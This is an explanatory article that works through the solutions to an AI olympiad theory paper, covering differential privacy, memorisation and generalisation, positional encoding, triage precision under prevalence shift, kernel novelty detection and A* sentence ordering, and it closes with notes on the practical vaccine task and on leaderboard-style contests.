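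More data can make the choice reliable again. With 1,000 records and ε = 0.1, the odds are back at 148 to 1. The word "necessarily" in the paper's answer is therefore rather strong. A smaller ε makes the choice less reliable, but with enough records the loss may be too small to notice.

Two of the remaining answers are plainly wrong. One is that differential privacy leaves accuracy untouched while training time grows exponentially. The other is that it is purely architectural and has no effect on the final weights. Developers usually achieve differential privacy by limiting how much each example can influence a training step and then adding random noise to the step. The noise ends up in the weights and is also why training is slower.

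The third answer is more of a problem, because it is partly true. According to this option, differential privacy works as a safeguard against overfitting, since it keeps the model from fitting individual data points too closely. The definition does imply something of the kind. Replace one training record with a fresh one from the same source, and the chance that the trained model makes a mistake on the original record can grow by a factor of at most *e*^ε. To the model, that original record is now an unseen case. It follows that, on average,

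true error ≤ *e*^ε × training error

With ε = 0.1 and a training error of 20%, the average error on new cases is at most 22.1%, so differential privacy does limit overfitting. However, the noise usually raises a private model's training error, and the model tends to be less accurate overall. The second answer is therefore the better description of "performance", but a student who knew the theory well had more reason to hesitate than one who had only heard that privacy reduces accuracy. Because the question had no room for an explanation, that hesitation could have lost the student three marks.

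Task 3 also refers to ethics more directly than any other task in the paper. IRCAI's director had said the olympiad should test ethics. The paper calls differential privacy an "ethical design constraint", but contestants only had to know a technical consequence of it. They did not have to decide how much accuracy a hospital, for example, should give up to protect its patients' privacy. None of the eight tasks mentions fairness between groups of people.

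The definition and the inequality about true error are university material. A strong school student could still have reached the right answer by common sense, because hiding information about individuals from a learning program ought to make learning harder.

### Task 4: why memorising is not learning

Task 4 is the first in the paper to require a real proof. Contestants had to show that a learner that memorises its training data and guesses on everything else does much worse on new cases than on the ones it has seen.

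Inputs come from a finite set *X* of size *k*, and an unknown function *f* gives each input its correct label, 0 or 1. The learner *A* receives a sample *S* of *m* inputs with their correct labels and produces a classifier *A*(*S*). If an input is in the sample, the classifier returns the label given there. For any other input, it picks 0 or 1 at random, with probability ½ each.

The task involves two kinds of error. The training error, *L*_S, is the share of the sample that the classifier gets wrong. The true error, *L*_(U,f), is the probability of a wrong label on an input drawn at random from all of *X*, with every input equally likely. Contestants had to prove that, whatever the function *f* and whatever the sample,

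*L*_(U,f)(*A*(*S*)) − *L*_S(*A*(*S*)) ≥ (*k* − *m*) / (2*k*)

The proof takes four steps.

1. The training error is 0. Every input in the sample has its correct label there, and the classifier repeats it. Only the true error remains on the left-hand side.
2. Let *d* be the number of *different* inputs in the sample. The same input may occur more than once, so *d* ≤ *m*.
3. The classifier is right on those *d* inputs. On each of the other *k* − *d* it is wrong with probability ½. Since every input has probability 1/*k*, the true error is (*k* − *d*) × (1/*k*) × ½ = (*k* − *d*) / (2*k*).
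4. Because *d* ≤ *m*, we have *k* − *d* ≥ *k* − *m*, so the true error is at least (*k* − *m*) / (2*k*). This is the required inequality.

Suppose a weather model has three yes-or-no features: whether the pressure is falling, whether it is humid and whether the wind is from the west. There are then 2³ = 8 possible inputs. If the sample consists of four days, two of which had the same weather, then *k* = 8, *m* = 4 and *d* = 3. The true error is 5/16, or about 31%, while the formula gives a lower bound of 4/16, or 25%. The repeated day accounts for the difference and is why the task uses "≥" instead of "=".

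With more features, memorising barely helps. Twenty yes-or-no features allow 1,048,576 different inputs. After 10,000 examples, the learner has zero training error but a true error of at least 49.5%, which is at best slightly better than tossing a coin.

#### A gap in the question

The inequality is not quite true as the paper states it. If the learner picks its random labels once and keeps them, its true error may fall below the bound. With ten inputs and six different ones in the sample, the learner has to guess four labels, and the formula gives a true error of at least 20%. But the learner has a 1 in 16 chance of guessing all four correctly, for a true error of 0, and a 4 in 16 chance of getting exactly one wrong, for a true error of 10%. The inequality therefore fails 31% of the time.

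The statement is correct if "error" means the average over the learner's random choices. Step 3 of the proof uses that meaning, and the person who set the question surely intended it. A careful contestant would have stated this assumption in a sentence, but it is unknown whether the jury deducted points from those who didn't.

#### Where the task comes from

Task 4's notation, including *A*(*S*) for the learner's output and *L*_S for the training error, matches that of *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014), a theory textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David. Ben-David also gave the lecture on statistical machine learning that IAIO added to its series in December. He or someone who teaches from the book may have set the task. The symbols are the hardest part of the task, so contestants who had watched the lecture or opened the book had an advantage.

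The textbook has a very similar learner, which predicts whether a papaya is tasty from its colour and softness. It labels a papaya tasty only if its sample contains a tasty one with exactly the same colour and softness. Both vary continuously, so a new papaya practically never has an exact match. Half of all papayas in the book's example are tasty, so the learner is wrong about half of all new papayas even though it makes no mistakes on its sample.

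A more general result from the book, the no-free-lunch theorem, applies to every learning method. If the sample is smaller than half the number of possible inputs, there is always some function *f* on which the method's true error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The main step of the proof pairs functions that differ only on one input outside the sample. The learner receives the same sample for both functions, so it can't tell them apart, and whatever label it predicts for that input is right for one and wrong for the other. Averaged over all possible functions, any method is therefore wrong on half of the inputs it hasn't seen, like the guesser in Task 4.

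In one of the exercises, readers prove that if there are at least *r* times as many inputs as examples, the average error on the worst function is at least ½ − 1/(2*r*). Substituting *k* = *rm* into the formula of Task 4 gives the same result. However, Task 4 concerns a single learner and holds for every function, whereas the exercise covers every learner but guarantees only that a bad function exists.

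Real learners avoid this problem because they don't treat all functions as equally plausible. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David suggest assuming that the tasty papayas fill a rectangle on a chart of colour and softness. A learner with that assumption can reasonably predict that an unseen papaya is tasty if it lies between two tasty ones on the chart. The assumption may be wrong, but without any assumption the learner has no basis for connecting the unseen papaya with the others.

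#### When memorising works

If the set of inputs is small and the sample is large, a learner can succeed by memorising. Course notes from UC Berkeley, *Probably Approximately Correct Definition*, give a number of examples that is always enough. To have a true error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, a memorising learner needs no more than

(*k* + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples, rounded up. (This ε is an error rate and has nothing to do with the privacy budget in Task 3.) For the weather model with eight inputs, an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence takes at most (8 + 3.0) / 0.1, or 110 days. For the model with twenty features, the same formula gives about 10.5 million.

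The number is larger than *k* because random examples repeat. If each day's weather is an independent random draw from the eight possibilities, a given input is missing from a sample of *m* days with probability (7/8)^*m*. After eight days this probability is 34%, so the memorising learner still has an average true error of 17%. The inequality in Task 4 does not help here, because its right-hand side is 0 when *m* = *k*.

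#### How hard was it?

The book's sample timetable for an introductory graduate course begins with the chapters that define these symbols. The University of Washington (2026) set an exercise from the first of those chapters as homework. Students had to prove how many examples a learner needs to find a rectangle like the one for papayas. The proof requires much more probability theory than Task 4.

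Task 4 uses university-level notation, but its mathematics is only counting, one fraction and the fact that a guess made by flipping a fair coin is wrong half the time. A school student with olympiad experience could find the proof in ten minutes after translating the symbols into words. Most of the rest of the 34-minute budget would go on that translation and on noticing that the sample may contain the same input twice. A student who overlooks the repeats gets an equation instead of the paper's inequality and proves only a special case.

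## The theory paper: tasks 5 to 8

Tasks 5 to 8 carry 46 of the paper's 62 marks, and each calls for a written argument. Le Ky Nam, the 14-year-old bronze medallist who ran out of time for Tasks 5 and 7, had a good grounding in mathematics. VietNamNet's *14-year-old Vietnamese prodigy earns medal at world AI Olympiad* (2026), a fuller version of his interview, reports that he had sat in on university classes in algebra and calculus, although he had taken his first AI course only about a year before the olympiad. The judges liked his neat handwriting.

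### Task 5: a clock for every word

Task 5 is about the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. A transformer splits a text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. Its central operation, self-attention, compares every token with every other and mixes their information according to how well they match.

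Self-attention processes all the tokens at once, which makes it fast but insensitive to their order. Li (2026) shows in *Position Encoding in Transformers* that reordering the input tokens only reorders the outputs in the same way. Self-attention would produce the same numbers for "dog" in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", so the network would have no information about who bit whom.

A *positional encoding* solves this problem. It is a second list of *d* numbers that depends only on the token's position, *pos*, and the network adds it to the embedding. The paper gives a formula for each pair of entries, where *i* runs from 0 to *d*/2 − 1:

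PE(*pos*, 2*i*) = sin(*pos* × ω)

PE(*pos*, 2*i* + 1) = cos(*pos* × ω), with ω = 1 / 10000^(2*i*/*d*)

If you plot the sine horizontally and the cosine vertically, each pair is the tip of a clock hand that starts at twelve and turns clockwise by the angle ω with every token. Li uses the same picture. With *d* = 8 there are four hands, which turn at 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 radians per token. The fastest goes round once in about 6 tokens and the slowest in about 6,283. The fast hand separates neighbouring tokens, and the slow ones distant tokens.

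Contestants had to choose the true statement about this encoding from a list of four and justify their choice. The true one is "Linear Translation": for any fixed offset *k*, the encoding at position *pos* + *k* is a linear function, in fact a rotation, of the encoding at *pos*. The proof needs only the formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum:

sin((*pos* + *k*)ω) = cos(*k*ω) sin(*pos* ω) + sin(*k*ω) cos(*pos* ω)

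cos((*pos* + *k*)ω) = −sin(*k*ω) sin(*pos* ω) + cos(*k*ω) cos(*pos* ω)

The right-hand side contains the old sine and cosine, with coefficients that depend on *k* but not on *pos*. The same rule therefore moves any token forward by *k* places, wherever it is in the text. For each pair, the rule turns the clock hand by the angle *k*ω. At position 2, for example, the fastest hand has the coordinates (0.909, −0.416). Moving it forward three places uses cos 3 = −0.990 and sin 3 = 0.141. The new sine is −0.990 × 0.909 + 0.141 × (−0.416) = −0.959, which is sin 5.

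The other statements are easy to refute. Since sin² + cos² = 1 for every pair, the encoding vector has length √(*d*/2) at every position. This rules out "Decay", the statement that the vector shrinks exponentially at later positions. The formula also does not contain the length of the sequence, so it has no midpoint, which "Symmetry" requires.

Two vectors are orthogonal if their *inner product*, found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results, is zero. For the encodings of two positions, the inner product is the sum of the cosines of the angles between their clock hands. With *d* = 8 and neighbouring positions, that is cos 1 + cos 0.1 + cos 0.01 + cos 0.001, or about 3.54 out of a possible 4, so the encodings of neighbours are nearly parallel.

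Both the formula and the answer come from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer. The paper states the linear property in half a sentence without proving it, so Task 5 amounts to supplying the proof. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) contains the full derivation. Contestants who knew either text would have recognised the answer, and the rest could have found it with school trigonometry in perhaps ten minutes. Among the longer tasks, these seven marks may have been the quickest to earn.

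It is less clear how much the property helps a network. Vaswani and colleagues chose the formula because they expected it to make relative positions easy to learn. They also trained a version that learned its own position vectors, and it produced nearly identical results.

Rotation has stayed in use longer than the formula, though. In the rotary method, a model rotates the two vectors that self-attention compares, each by an angle proportional to its token's position, instead of adding anything to the embedding. Their inner product then depends on how far apart the tokens are, not on where they are in the text. *ConvPE* (2026) describes this method as widely adopted in modern language models, but mentions Kimi K3 as an exception because some of its layers have no explicit position encoding. Such a model can still pick up the order indirectly, because each token can attend only to the tokens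 before it.

### Task 6: a triage system and its mistakes

Task 6 starts with a page of definitions, two of which are essential. The *recall* for a class is the share of its true members that the classifier finds. The *precision* is the share of the cases assigned to the class that actually belong to it. Accuracy, as usual, is the share of all cases labelled correctly. The paper also defines specificity and macro-averages, but none of the questions uses them. It calls the problem "multi-label", which normally means that one case can have several labels at once, but here each message belongs to exactly one class.

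#### When three measures agree

In the first part, a classifier has two classes, 0 and 1, and its accuracy happens to equal both its precision and its recall for class 1. Contestants had to prove that the two classes must then be the same size. Call the numbers of cases as follows:

| | Labelled 1 | Labelled 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Truly 1 | *a* | *b* |
| Truly 0 | *c* | *d* |

Precision is *a*/(*a* + *c*) and recall is *a*/(*a* + *b*). If they are equal, then *b* = *c*, and accuracy becomes (*a* + *d*)/(*a* + *d* + 2*b*). Setting this equal to the recall and multiplying out gives

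(*a* + *d*)(*a* + *b*) = *a*(*a* + *d* + 2*b*)

Most terms cancel, leaving *bd* = *ab*, so *d* = *a*. Class 1 has *a* + *b* members, and class 0 has the same number, since *c* + *d* = *b* + *a*.

The last step divides by *b*, so *b* must not be zero. The paper ensures this by assuming that the classifier makes both correct and incorrect predictions for every class. Without this assumption the claim is false, because a perfect classifier has accuracy, precision and recall of 1 whatever the sizes of the classes.

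#### The same classifier with fewer emergencies

The other two parts concern a public-health service that sorts incoming messages into urgent (U), semi-urgent (S) and non-urgent (N). Its developers deliberately put extra urgent and semi-urgent messages into the training data. On those data, the classifier produced these results:

| True class | Labelled urgent | Labelled semi-urgent | Labelled non-urgent | Total |
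|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 200 | 30 | 20 | 250 |
| Semi-urgent | 30 | 270 | 50 | 350 |
| Non-urgent | 10 | 30 | 360 | 400 |

Urgent messages make up 25% of the training data, semi-urgent ones 35% and non-urgent ones 40%. In real use, the shares are 5%, 15% and 80%. Contestants could assume that the classifier labels each kind of message with the same probabilities in both settings, so an urgent message still has an 80% chance of being labelled urgent. They had to calculate the precision for "urgent" in each setting.

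Let π(*i*) be the share of class *i* among all messages and P(U|*i*) the probability that a message of class *i* gets the label "urgent". The share of messages that belong to class *i* *and* get this label is π(*i*) P(U|*i*). Adding up the three classes gives the share of all messages labelled urgent, and only the part from class U is correct. Therefore

precision = π(U) P(U|U) / [π(U) P(U|U) + π(S) P(U|S) + π(N) P(U|N)]

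The table gives P(U|U) = 200/250 = 0.8, P(U|S) = 30/350 = 0.0857 and P(U|N) = 10/400 = 0.025. In training, the precision is

0.25 × 0.8 / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.0857 + 0.40 × 0.025) = 0.2 / 0.24 = 0.83

and in use it is

0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.0857 + 0.80 × 0.025) = 0.04 / 0.0729 = 0.55

Whole numbers make the drop easier to see. Of 7,000 real messages, 350 are urgent, and the classifier finds 280 of them. It also labels 90 of the 1,050 semi-urgent messages and 140 of the 5,600 non-urgent ones urgent. That makes 510 alarms, 230 of them false.

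Contestants also had to explain why precision changes when recall does not. Recall for "urgent" uses only the urgent row of the table, so the number of other messages doesn't affect it. Precision uses the whole "labelled urgent" column, which includes non-urgent messages labelled urgent by mistake. There were 1.6 non-urgent messages for every urgent one in training, and there are 16 in use. The classifier mislabels the same share of non-urgent messages as before, but this now produces ten times as many false alarms for each urgent message.

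Accuracy, by contrast, rises from 83% in training to 87.6% in use, because the classifier is best at recognising non-urgent messages, which are now the great majority. Staff who watched only the accuracy would think the system had improved.

Real medical software has the same problem. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations for radiologists, describes a program with European and American clearance that looks for unsuspected blood clots in the lungs. It detects 94% of clots and raises no alarm for 95% of patients without clots. At a hospital where 3% of patients have such a clot, 63% of its alarms are false. *Artificial Intelligence in Pulmonary Hypertension*, a review of AI for a disease of the lung arteries, calls this the "prevalence trap" and traces it partly to artificially balanced data sets, like the one in the task.

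The assumption that the classifier's rates stay the same is convenient but risky. *The evaluation crisis in artificial intelligence‐driven computational biology* says only that they *may* stay stable when a disease becomes rarer. If the patients also differ, for example in age or stage of disease, the rates need adjusting too. Another weakness of the task is that the table shows results on the training set, where any overfitting would inflate the scores, so even a recall of 80% may be too much to expect on new messages.

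#### Why the most accurate rule can be the wrong one

The last part assigns a cost to each mistake. Labelling an urgent message non-urgent has a cost of 100, and labelling it semi-urgent has a cost of 20. Labelling a semi-urgent message non-urgent has a cost of 10, and labelling it urgent has a cost of 5. Any wrong label on a non-urgent message has a cost of 1. Contestants had to explain why a rule chosen for its training accuracy can have a higher cost in use than one chosen to minimise the expected cost in use.

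If both strategies choose from the same rules, maximising accuracy can by definition at best tie with minimising the cost directly. It can do worse because accuracy counts every mistake equally, while the costs differ by a factor of 100. Training accuracy also weights each class by its share of the training data, which is wrong for real use.

The costs can favour a label that is unlikely to be right. Suppose the system considers a message 10% likely to be urgent, 20% semi-urgent and 70% non-urgent. "Non-urgent" is the label most likely to be right, but its expected cost is 0.1 × 100 + 0.2 × 10 = 12. The expected cost of "semi-urgent" is 0.1 × 20 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.7. "Urgent" has the lowest expected cost, 0.2 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.7, even though it has a 90% chance of being wrong.

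The same thing can happen to a whole classifier. The one in the paper costs 0.88 per message in use, and almost half of that comes from the few urgent messages it labels non-urgent, 28 in every 7,000. Now imagine a more cautious classifier with these results on the same training data:

| True class | Labelled urgent | Labelled semi-urgent | Labelled non-urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 240 | 10 | 0 |
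| Semi-urgent | 90 | 250 | 10 |
| Non-urgent | 40 | 60 | 300 |

Its training accuracy is 79%, so someone maximising accuracy would reject it in favour of the original with 83%. In use, however, its expected cost is

0.05 × (10 × 20)/250 + 0.15 × (90 × 5 + 10 × 10)/350 + 0.80 × (40 + 60)/400 = 0.48

which is little more than half the original's. It makes more mistakes, but they are cheap ones.

In use, the cautious classifier's precision for "urgent" would be only 29%, so about seven in ten alarms would be false, a problem the paper does not mention. A fixed cost of 1 per false alarm ignores the risk that staff will stop believing the alarms or have no time left for the real ones. *ESR Essentials* warns of overwhelmed clinics for this reason. Setting the costs is probably the hardest ethical decision in a triage system, but the contestants did not have to make it because the paper supplied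 the costs.

### Task 7: how far is too far from normal?

*Novelty detection* means recognising that a new case is unlike all the examples a program has learned from. It is useful when only normal examples are available, as with a machine that has never broken down. The detector in Task 7 draws a sphere around the normal examples and reports anything outside it. This is difficult because the sphere may lie in a space with too many dimensions to write down.

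#### Distances without coordinates

A function φ turns each data point into a vector in this *feature space*. A *kernel* is a shortcut that gives the inner product of two such vectors directly from the original points:

κ(*x*, *z*) = ⟨φ(*x*), φ(*z*)⟩

A kernel that squares the ordinary inner product shows how much work this saves. For points with two coordinates,

(*x*₁*z*₁ + *x*₂*z*₂)² = *x*₁²*z*₁² + 2*x*₁*x*₂*z*₁*z*₂ + *x*₂²*z*₂²

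The right-hand side is the inner product of the vectors (*x*₁², √2 *x*₁*x*₂, *x*₂²) and (*z*₁², √2 *z*₁*z*₂, *z*₂²), but there is no need to calculate those vectors. With two coordinates, this saves very little computation. *Kernel Methods for Learning*, a set of lecture slides by IAIO's president (Shawe-Taylor, 2013), gives the example of images with 32 by 32 pixels. The same kernel then works in a space of about a million dimensions and needs only one extra multiplication per pair of images.

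Contestants first had to express the distance between φ(*x*) and the centre of mass of *m* examples using nothing but kernel values. The centre is the average

*c* = (1/*m*) Σ φ(*x*ᵢ)

The squared length of any vector is its inner product with itself. Expanding this for φ(*x*) − *c*, just as one expands (*a* − *b*)², gives

‖φ(*x*) − *c*‖² = ⟨φ(*x*), φ(*x*)⟩ − 2⟨φ(*x*), *c*⟩ + ⟨*c*, *c*⟩

The first term is κ(*x*, *x*). In the others, replace *c* by the average and take the sums outside the inner products. Every inner product that remains is between two data points, so it is a kernel value:

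‖φ(*x*) − *c*‖² = κ(*x*, *x*) − (2/*m*) Σ κ(*x*, *x*ᵢ) + (1/*m*²) ΣΣ κ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

The distance is the square root of this. One check uses the examples 0 and 2, the test point 4 and the simplest kernel, κ(*x*, *y*) = *xy*, which leaves numbers unchanged. The first term is 16, the second is (2/2) × (0 + 8) = 8, and the third is (1/4) × (0 + 0 + 0 + 4) = 1. The squared distance is 16 − 8 + 1 = 9, so the distance is 3. This is correct because the centre of 0 and 2 is 1, and 4 − 1 = 3.

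#### The detector

In the second part, contestants must write pseudocode, an outline of a program that need not follow the rules of any programming language. The sphere should be the smallest one around the centre of mass that contains all the training data, so its radius is the distance from the centre to the farthest example.

1. Calculate *A* = (1/*m*²) ΣΣ κ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) once and store it.
2. For each example *x*ᵢ, calculate its squared distance from the centre, κ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ) − (2/*m*) Σ κ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) + *A*.
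3. Let *r*² be the largest of these values.
4. For a test point *x*, calculate the squared distance in the same way. If it is greater than *r*², report "novel"; otherwise report "normal".

With the examples 0 and 2, the radius is 1. The test point 4 is at a distance of 3, so it is novel.

The choice of kernel can reverse the detector's result. Suppose a valve normally gives a reading of 0 (closed) or 10 (open), and a reading of 5 means it is stuck halfway. With κ(*x*, *y*) = *xy*, the centre is 5, so the detector treats 5 as the most normal reading possible. The Gaussian kernel, κ(*x*, *y*) = exp(−(*x* − *y*)²/2), is 1 for identical readings and almost 0 for distant ones. With this kernel, the squared distance from the centre is about 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5 for each of the two normal readings and about 1 − 0 + 0.5 = 1.5 for the reading of 5, so the detector reports the stuck valve.

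The method's main weakness is that a single bad example can inflate the sphere. If someone adds a mistyped 200 to the examples 0 and 2, then with the simple kernel the centre moves to 67.3 and the radius grows to 132.7, so the detector accepts everything from −65 to 200. In his slides, Shawe-Taylor describes a more robust version that allows some examples to lie outside the sphere, with a penalty, and finds the best centre instead of using the average.

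#### Leaving one example out

The third part is about what happens to the centre when one example, *x*ⱼ, leaves the training set. The *m* vectors add up to *mc*, so the new centre is

*c*′ = (*mc* − φ(*x*ⱼ)) / (*m* − 1) = *c* + (*c* − φ(*x*ⱼ)) / (*m* − 1)

The centre therefore moves directly away from φ(*x*ⱼ), by 1/(*m* − 1) of the distance between them, as the paper claims. For example, the centre of 0, 2 and 7 is 3. Removing the 7 moves the centre to 1, a shift of 2, which is half the distance from 3 to 7.

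In the last and hardest part, contestants had to show that a *leave-one-out* test on *m* examples produces at most one error if the detector enlarges its radius by the factor *m*/(*m* − 2). In this test, each example takes a turn as the test point while the detector trains on the rest, and an error occurs if the test point lies outside the resulting sphere.

Let *D* be the distance from the original centre to the farthest example, and suppose we leave out any other example, *x*ⱼ, at distance *D*ⱼ ≤ *D* from that centre.

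1. The centre moves away from φ(*x*ⱼ) by *D*ⱼ/(*m* − 1). The distance between them becomes *D*ⱼ + *D*ⱼ/(*m* − 1), which is at most *D* × *m*/(*m* − 1).
2. The farthest example is still in the training set. The centre can have moved towards it by at most *D*/(*m* − 1), so its distance from the new centre is at least *D* − *D*/(*m* − 1) = *D* × (*m* − 2)/(*m* − 1). The new sphere contains this example, so its radius is at least as large.
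3. Multiplying that radius by *m*/(*m* − 2) gives at least *D* × *m*/(*m* − 1). By step 1, *x*ⱼ lies inside the enlarged sphere.

Only the farthest example itself can cause an error, so there is at most one.

The factor cannot be any smaller. Take the numbers −6, 0, 0 and 6. Without the 6, the centre is −2 and the radius is 4. The factor is 4/2 = 2, which enlarges the radius to 8, exactly the distance from −2 to 6. The 6 therefore lies on the boundary, and by symmetry so does the −6 when it is left out. With any smaller factor, both would be errors. The example also settles an ambiguity in the paper's wording, which is to increase the radius "by" *m*/(*m* − 2). Adding 2 to the radius would give only 6 and leave both numbers outside, so "by" must mean multiplication here.

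The result gives a useful limit on false alarms. If the enlarged detector is trained on 999 normal examples and one more is drawn from the same source, each of the 1,000 is equally likely to be the one drawn last. At most one of them would cause an error, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 1 in 1,000. The enlargement needed is only 0.2%. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a detector could satisfy it with a sphere so large that it never detects an anomaly.

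Shawe-Taylor may well have set this task himself. The index to his textbook, *Pattern analysis algorithms described in the book*, lists an algorithm called "Simple novelty detection", and he has worked on the subject since the 1990s. *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection* (Schoelkopf, Williamson and colleagues, 1999) describes a method he helped develop, in which the user decides in advance how often a test point should fall outside the normal region.

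The notation is the main obstacle for a school student. Anyone who can expand (*a* − *b*)² and knows what vectors are can do the first three parts, which carry 8 of the 13 marks. The final proof is a proper olympiad problem, because students have to think of looking at the farthest example without a hint.

### Task 8: putting a scrambled sentence in order

In Task 8, a computer receives *N* different words in no particular order and has to find the most probable sentence that uses each of them once. It has a *bigram model*, a table of the probability that one word follows another. The probability of a sentence is the product of these values for each consecutive pair, from a start marker to an end marker.

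Always choosing the likeliest next word can go badly wrong. Suppose the words are "sleep" and "well", with these probabilities:

| After | "sleep" | "well" | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| "sleep" | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| "well" | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

"Well" is the more likely first word, but "sleep well" is the more likely phrase, with a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.324, compared with 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.006 for "well sleep".

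Contestants had to design a search with A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard algorithm for finding the lowest-cost route to a goal. The paper converts each probability *P* into a cost, −ln *P*, so that multiplying probabilities becomes adding costs and the most probable sentence has the lowest total cost. For each partial solution, A* adds the cost so far, *g*, to an estimate of the remaining cost, *h*, called a heuristic. It always extends the partial solution with the lowest sum.

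#### What the search needs to remember

A state can consist of the last word placed and the set *R* of words still to place. The search starts with the start marker as the last word placed and all *N* words in *R*. From each state it can move to any word in *R*, which is then removed from *R*. Once *R* is empty, it can only move to the end marker, which is the goal. Each move adds its −ln *P* to *g*.

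This choice of state greatly reduces the work. Fifteen words have 15!, or about 1.3 trillion, possible orders. But what can follow a partial sentence depends only on which words have been placed and which came last, so many partial sentences share a state. The number of states is *N* × 2^(*N* − 1) + 2, which is 245,762 for 15 words. According to the paper, a search without a real heuristic (*h* = 0) is intractable for more than 15 words. That is true if the program treats every partial sentence separately, but a laptop could handle a few hundred thousand states without any heuristic. At 30 words there are about 16 billion states, and a good heuristic is far more valuable.

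#### An estimate that is never too high

The paper contains a strong hint: in a finished sentence, every word still to place has exactly one word or marker directly before it. The heuristic can therefore give each remaining word its cheapest possible predecessor:

*h* = Σ min *C*(*u*, *t*)

Here *t* runs over the words in *R* and the end marker, and *C*(*u*, *t*) is the cost of placing *t* after *u*. The minimum is over every *u* other than *t* that is either in *R* or the last word placed. At the goal, *h* is 0.

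In the example, the search can begin with either word. Starting with "well" has a cost of −ln 0.6 = 0.51. For the rest, "sleep" can only follow "well", at a cost of 2.30, and the end marker's lowest cost is 0.11, also after "well". The total is 2.92. Starting with "sleep" has a higher initial cost, 0.92, but the estimate for the rest is only 0.11 + 0.11, for a total of 1.13. A* therefore continues with "sleep" and finds the right sentence without ever exploring sentences that start with "well".

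The estimate for "well" was too low because "well" served as the predecessor of both "sleep" and the end marker, which cannot happen in a real sentence. Requiring a different predecessor for each word would give a more accurate estimate but take longer to calculate at every state.

#### The two proofs

The heuristic has to be *admissible*, meaning it can underestimate the true remaining cost but never exceed it, because an overestimate could make A* discard the best sentence. In the best completion of the sentence, each remaining word and the end marker has one predecessor, and the cost of that step is at least the minimum over all possible predecessors. Since *h* is the sum of these minimums, the true remaining cost is at least *h*.

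The paper also requires *h* to be *monotonic*, meaning that for every move from a state *n* to a state *n*′, *h*(*n*) must be at most the cost of the move plus *h*(*n*′). Suppose the move places the word *w* after the last word, *v*.

1. The term for *w* disappears from the sum. It was a minimum over several predecessors including *v*, so it was at most *C*(*v*, *w*), the cost of the move.
2. Every other term stays, but *v* is no longer available as a predecessor. A minimum over fewer choices can only stay the same or rise, so these terms add up to at most *h*(*n*′).
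3. Together, *h*(*n*) ≤ *C*(*v*, *w*) + *h*(*n*′). When the move is to the end marker, *h*(*n*) is exactly the cost of the move and *h*(*n*′) is 0, so the inequality still holds.

Monotonicity matters here because different partial sentences can lead to the same state. It guarantees that A* has found the best route to a state when it first expands that state, so it never has to go back. Monotonicity also implies admissibility, because summing the inequality along the best route to the goal gives the same result as the first proof. A contestant who noticed this could have earned the marks for both properties by proving monotonicity and adding the one-line sum.

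Translation programs have usually given up the guarantee of finding the best sentence to run faster. Vaswani and colleagues built the first transformer for translation, and it chose its sentences by beam search, which keeps only the most promising partial sentences at each step, four in this case, and drops the rest for good.

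## The practical exam: building a model for a vaccine problem

In the Practical round, contestants had five hours to program a machine learning model for a problem about vaccines. The vaccine topic seems to be known only from one sentence in VietNamNet's interview with Le Ky Nam, the Vietnamese bronze medallist. IRCAI described the topic more loosely as "real sustainability challenges", which is compatible with Nam's account because the UN's Sustainable Development Goals include access to affordable vaccines for all. The plural "challenges" may mean there were several problems, but Nam mentioned only one.

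The theory paper is on the website of ELTE, a university in Budapest, but the practical task does not seem to be public. Neither IRCAI's announcement nor its closing report contains the task statement or the data. IRCAI also did not explain how Zindi scored the models, or whether contestants could use outside tools or AI assistants. The Ukrainian, Romanian and Vietnamese reports on the contest omit the same details.

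The students' task is hard to infer from the word "vaccines" alone. They might have had to predict which children will miss their next dose, how many doses a clinic will need next month, or whether a post about vaccines is misleading. The first task is a yes-or-no prediction about each child, the second is a prediction of a quantity, and the third requires a model that can process text.

The first edition, in Riyadh, is the best clue to the kind of data the students used. According to Zindi (2024), contestants there had to predict wildfires in the Middle East and North Africa from historical data, land use and elevation. A feature that combines rainfall with land use may help more than either alone, because a dry summer matters more on a wooded slope than in a desert. Data of this kind usually come as tables or maps. If IRCAI kept to this pattern, the students in Ljubljana probably worked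 with tables about people, clinics or regions rather than data on the molecules in a vaccine.

### How a prediction contest works

Suppose a health service has records of 6,000 children and wants to know who will miss their next vaccination. A contest on a platform like Zindi would then go as follows. (The numbers are invented.)

1. The organisers give contestants 5,000 records as training data. Each contains the child's features, such as age and distance from the clinic, and a label, which is whether the child missed the dose.
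2. They also hand out the features of the other 1,000 children, the test data, but keep the labels secret.
3. Each contestant trains a model on the 5,000 records, uses it to predict the missing labels and uploads a file with the 1,000 predictions.
4. The platform compares some of these predictions, say those for 300 children, with the secret labels. It shows the score on a public leaderboard. Contestants don't know which 300 children count.
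5. Contestants improve their models and upload new predictions until time runs out.
6. The platform then ranks everyone by the predictions for the other 700 children. This final ranking is called the private leaderboard.

The split into 300 and 700 follows a contest for African students and developers, in which Zindi (2026) used 30% of the test data for the public leaderboard and 70% for the final ranking. IRCAI did not report a split for Ljubljana, but the olympiad probably also hid part of the test data, since that is Zindi's normal practice.

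A closer comparison in time and subject is Zindi's *AI4EAC Climate & Health Risk Prediction Challenge* (2026), a contest for beginners that ran for one day a month after the olympiad. Zindi scored it with two measures. The first, F1, combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

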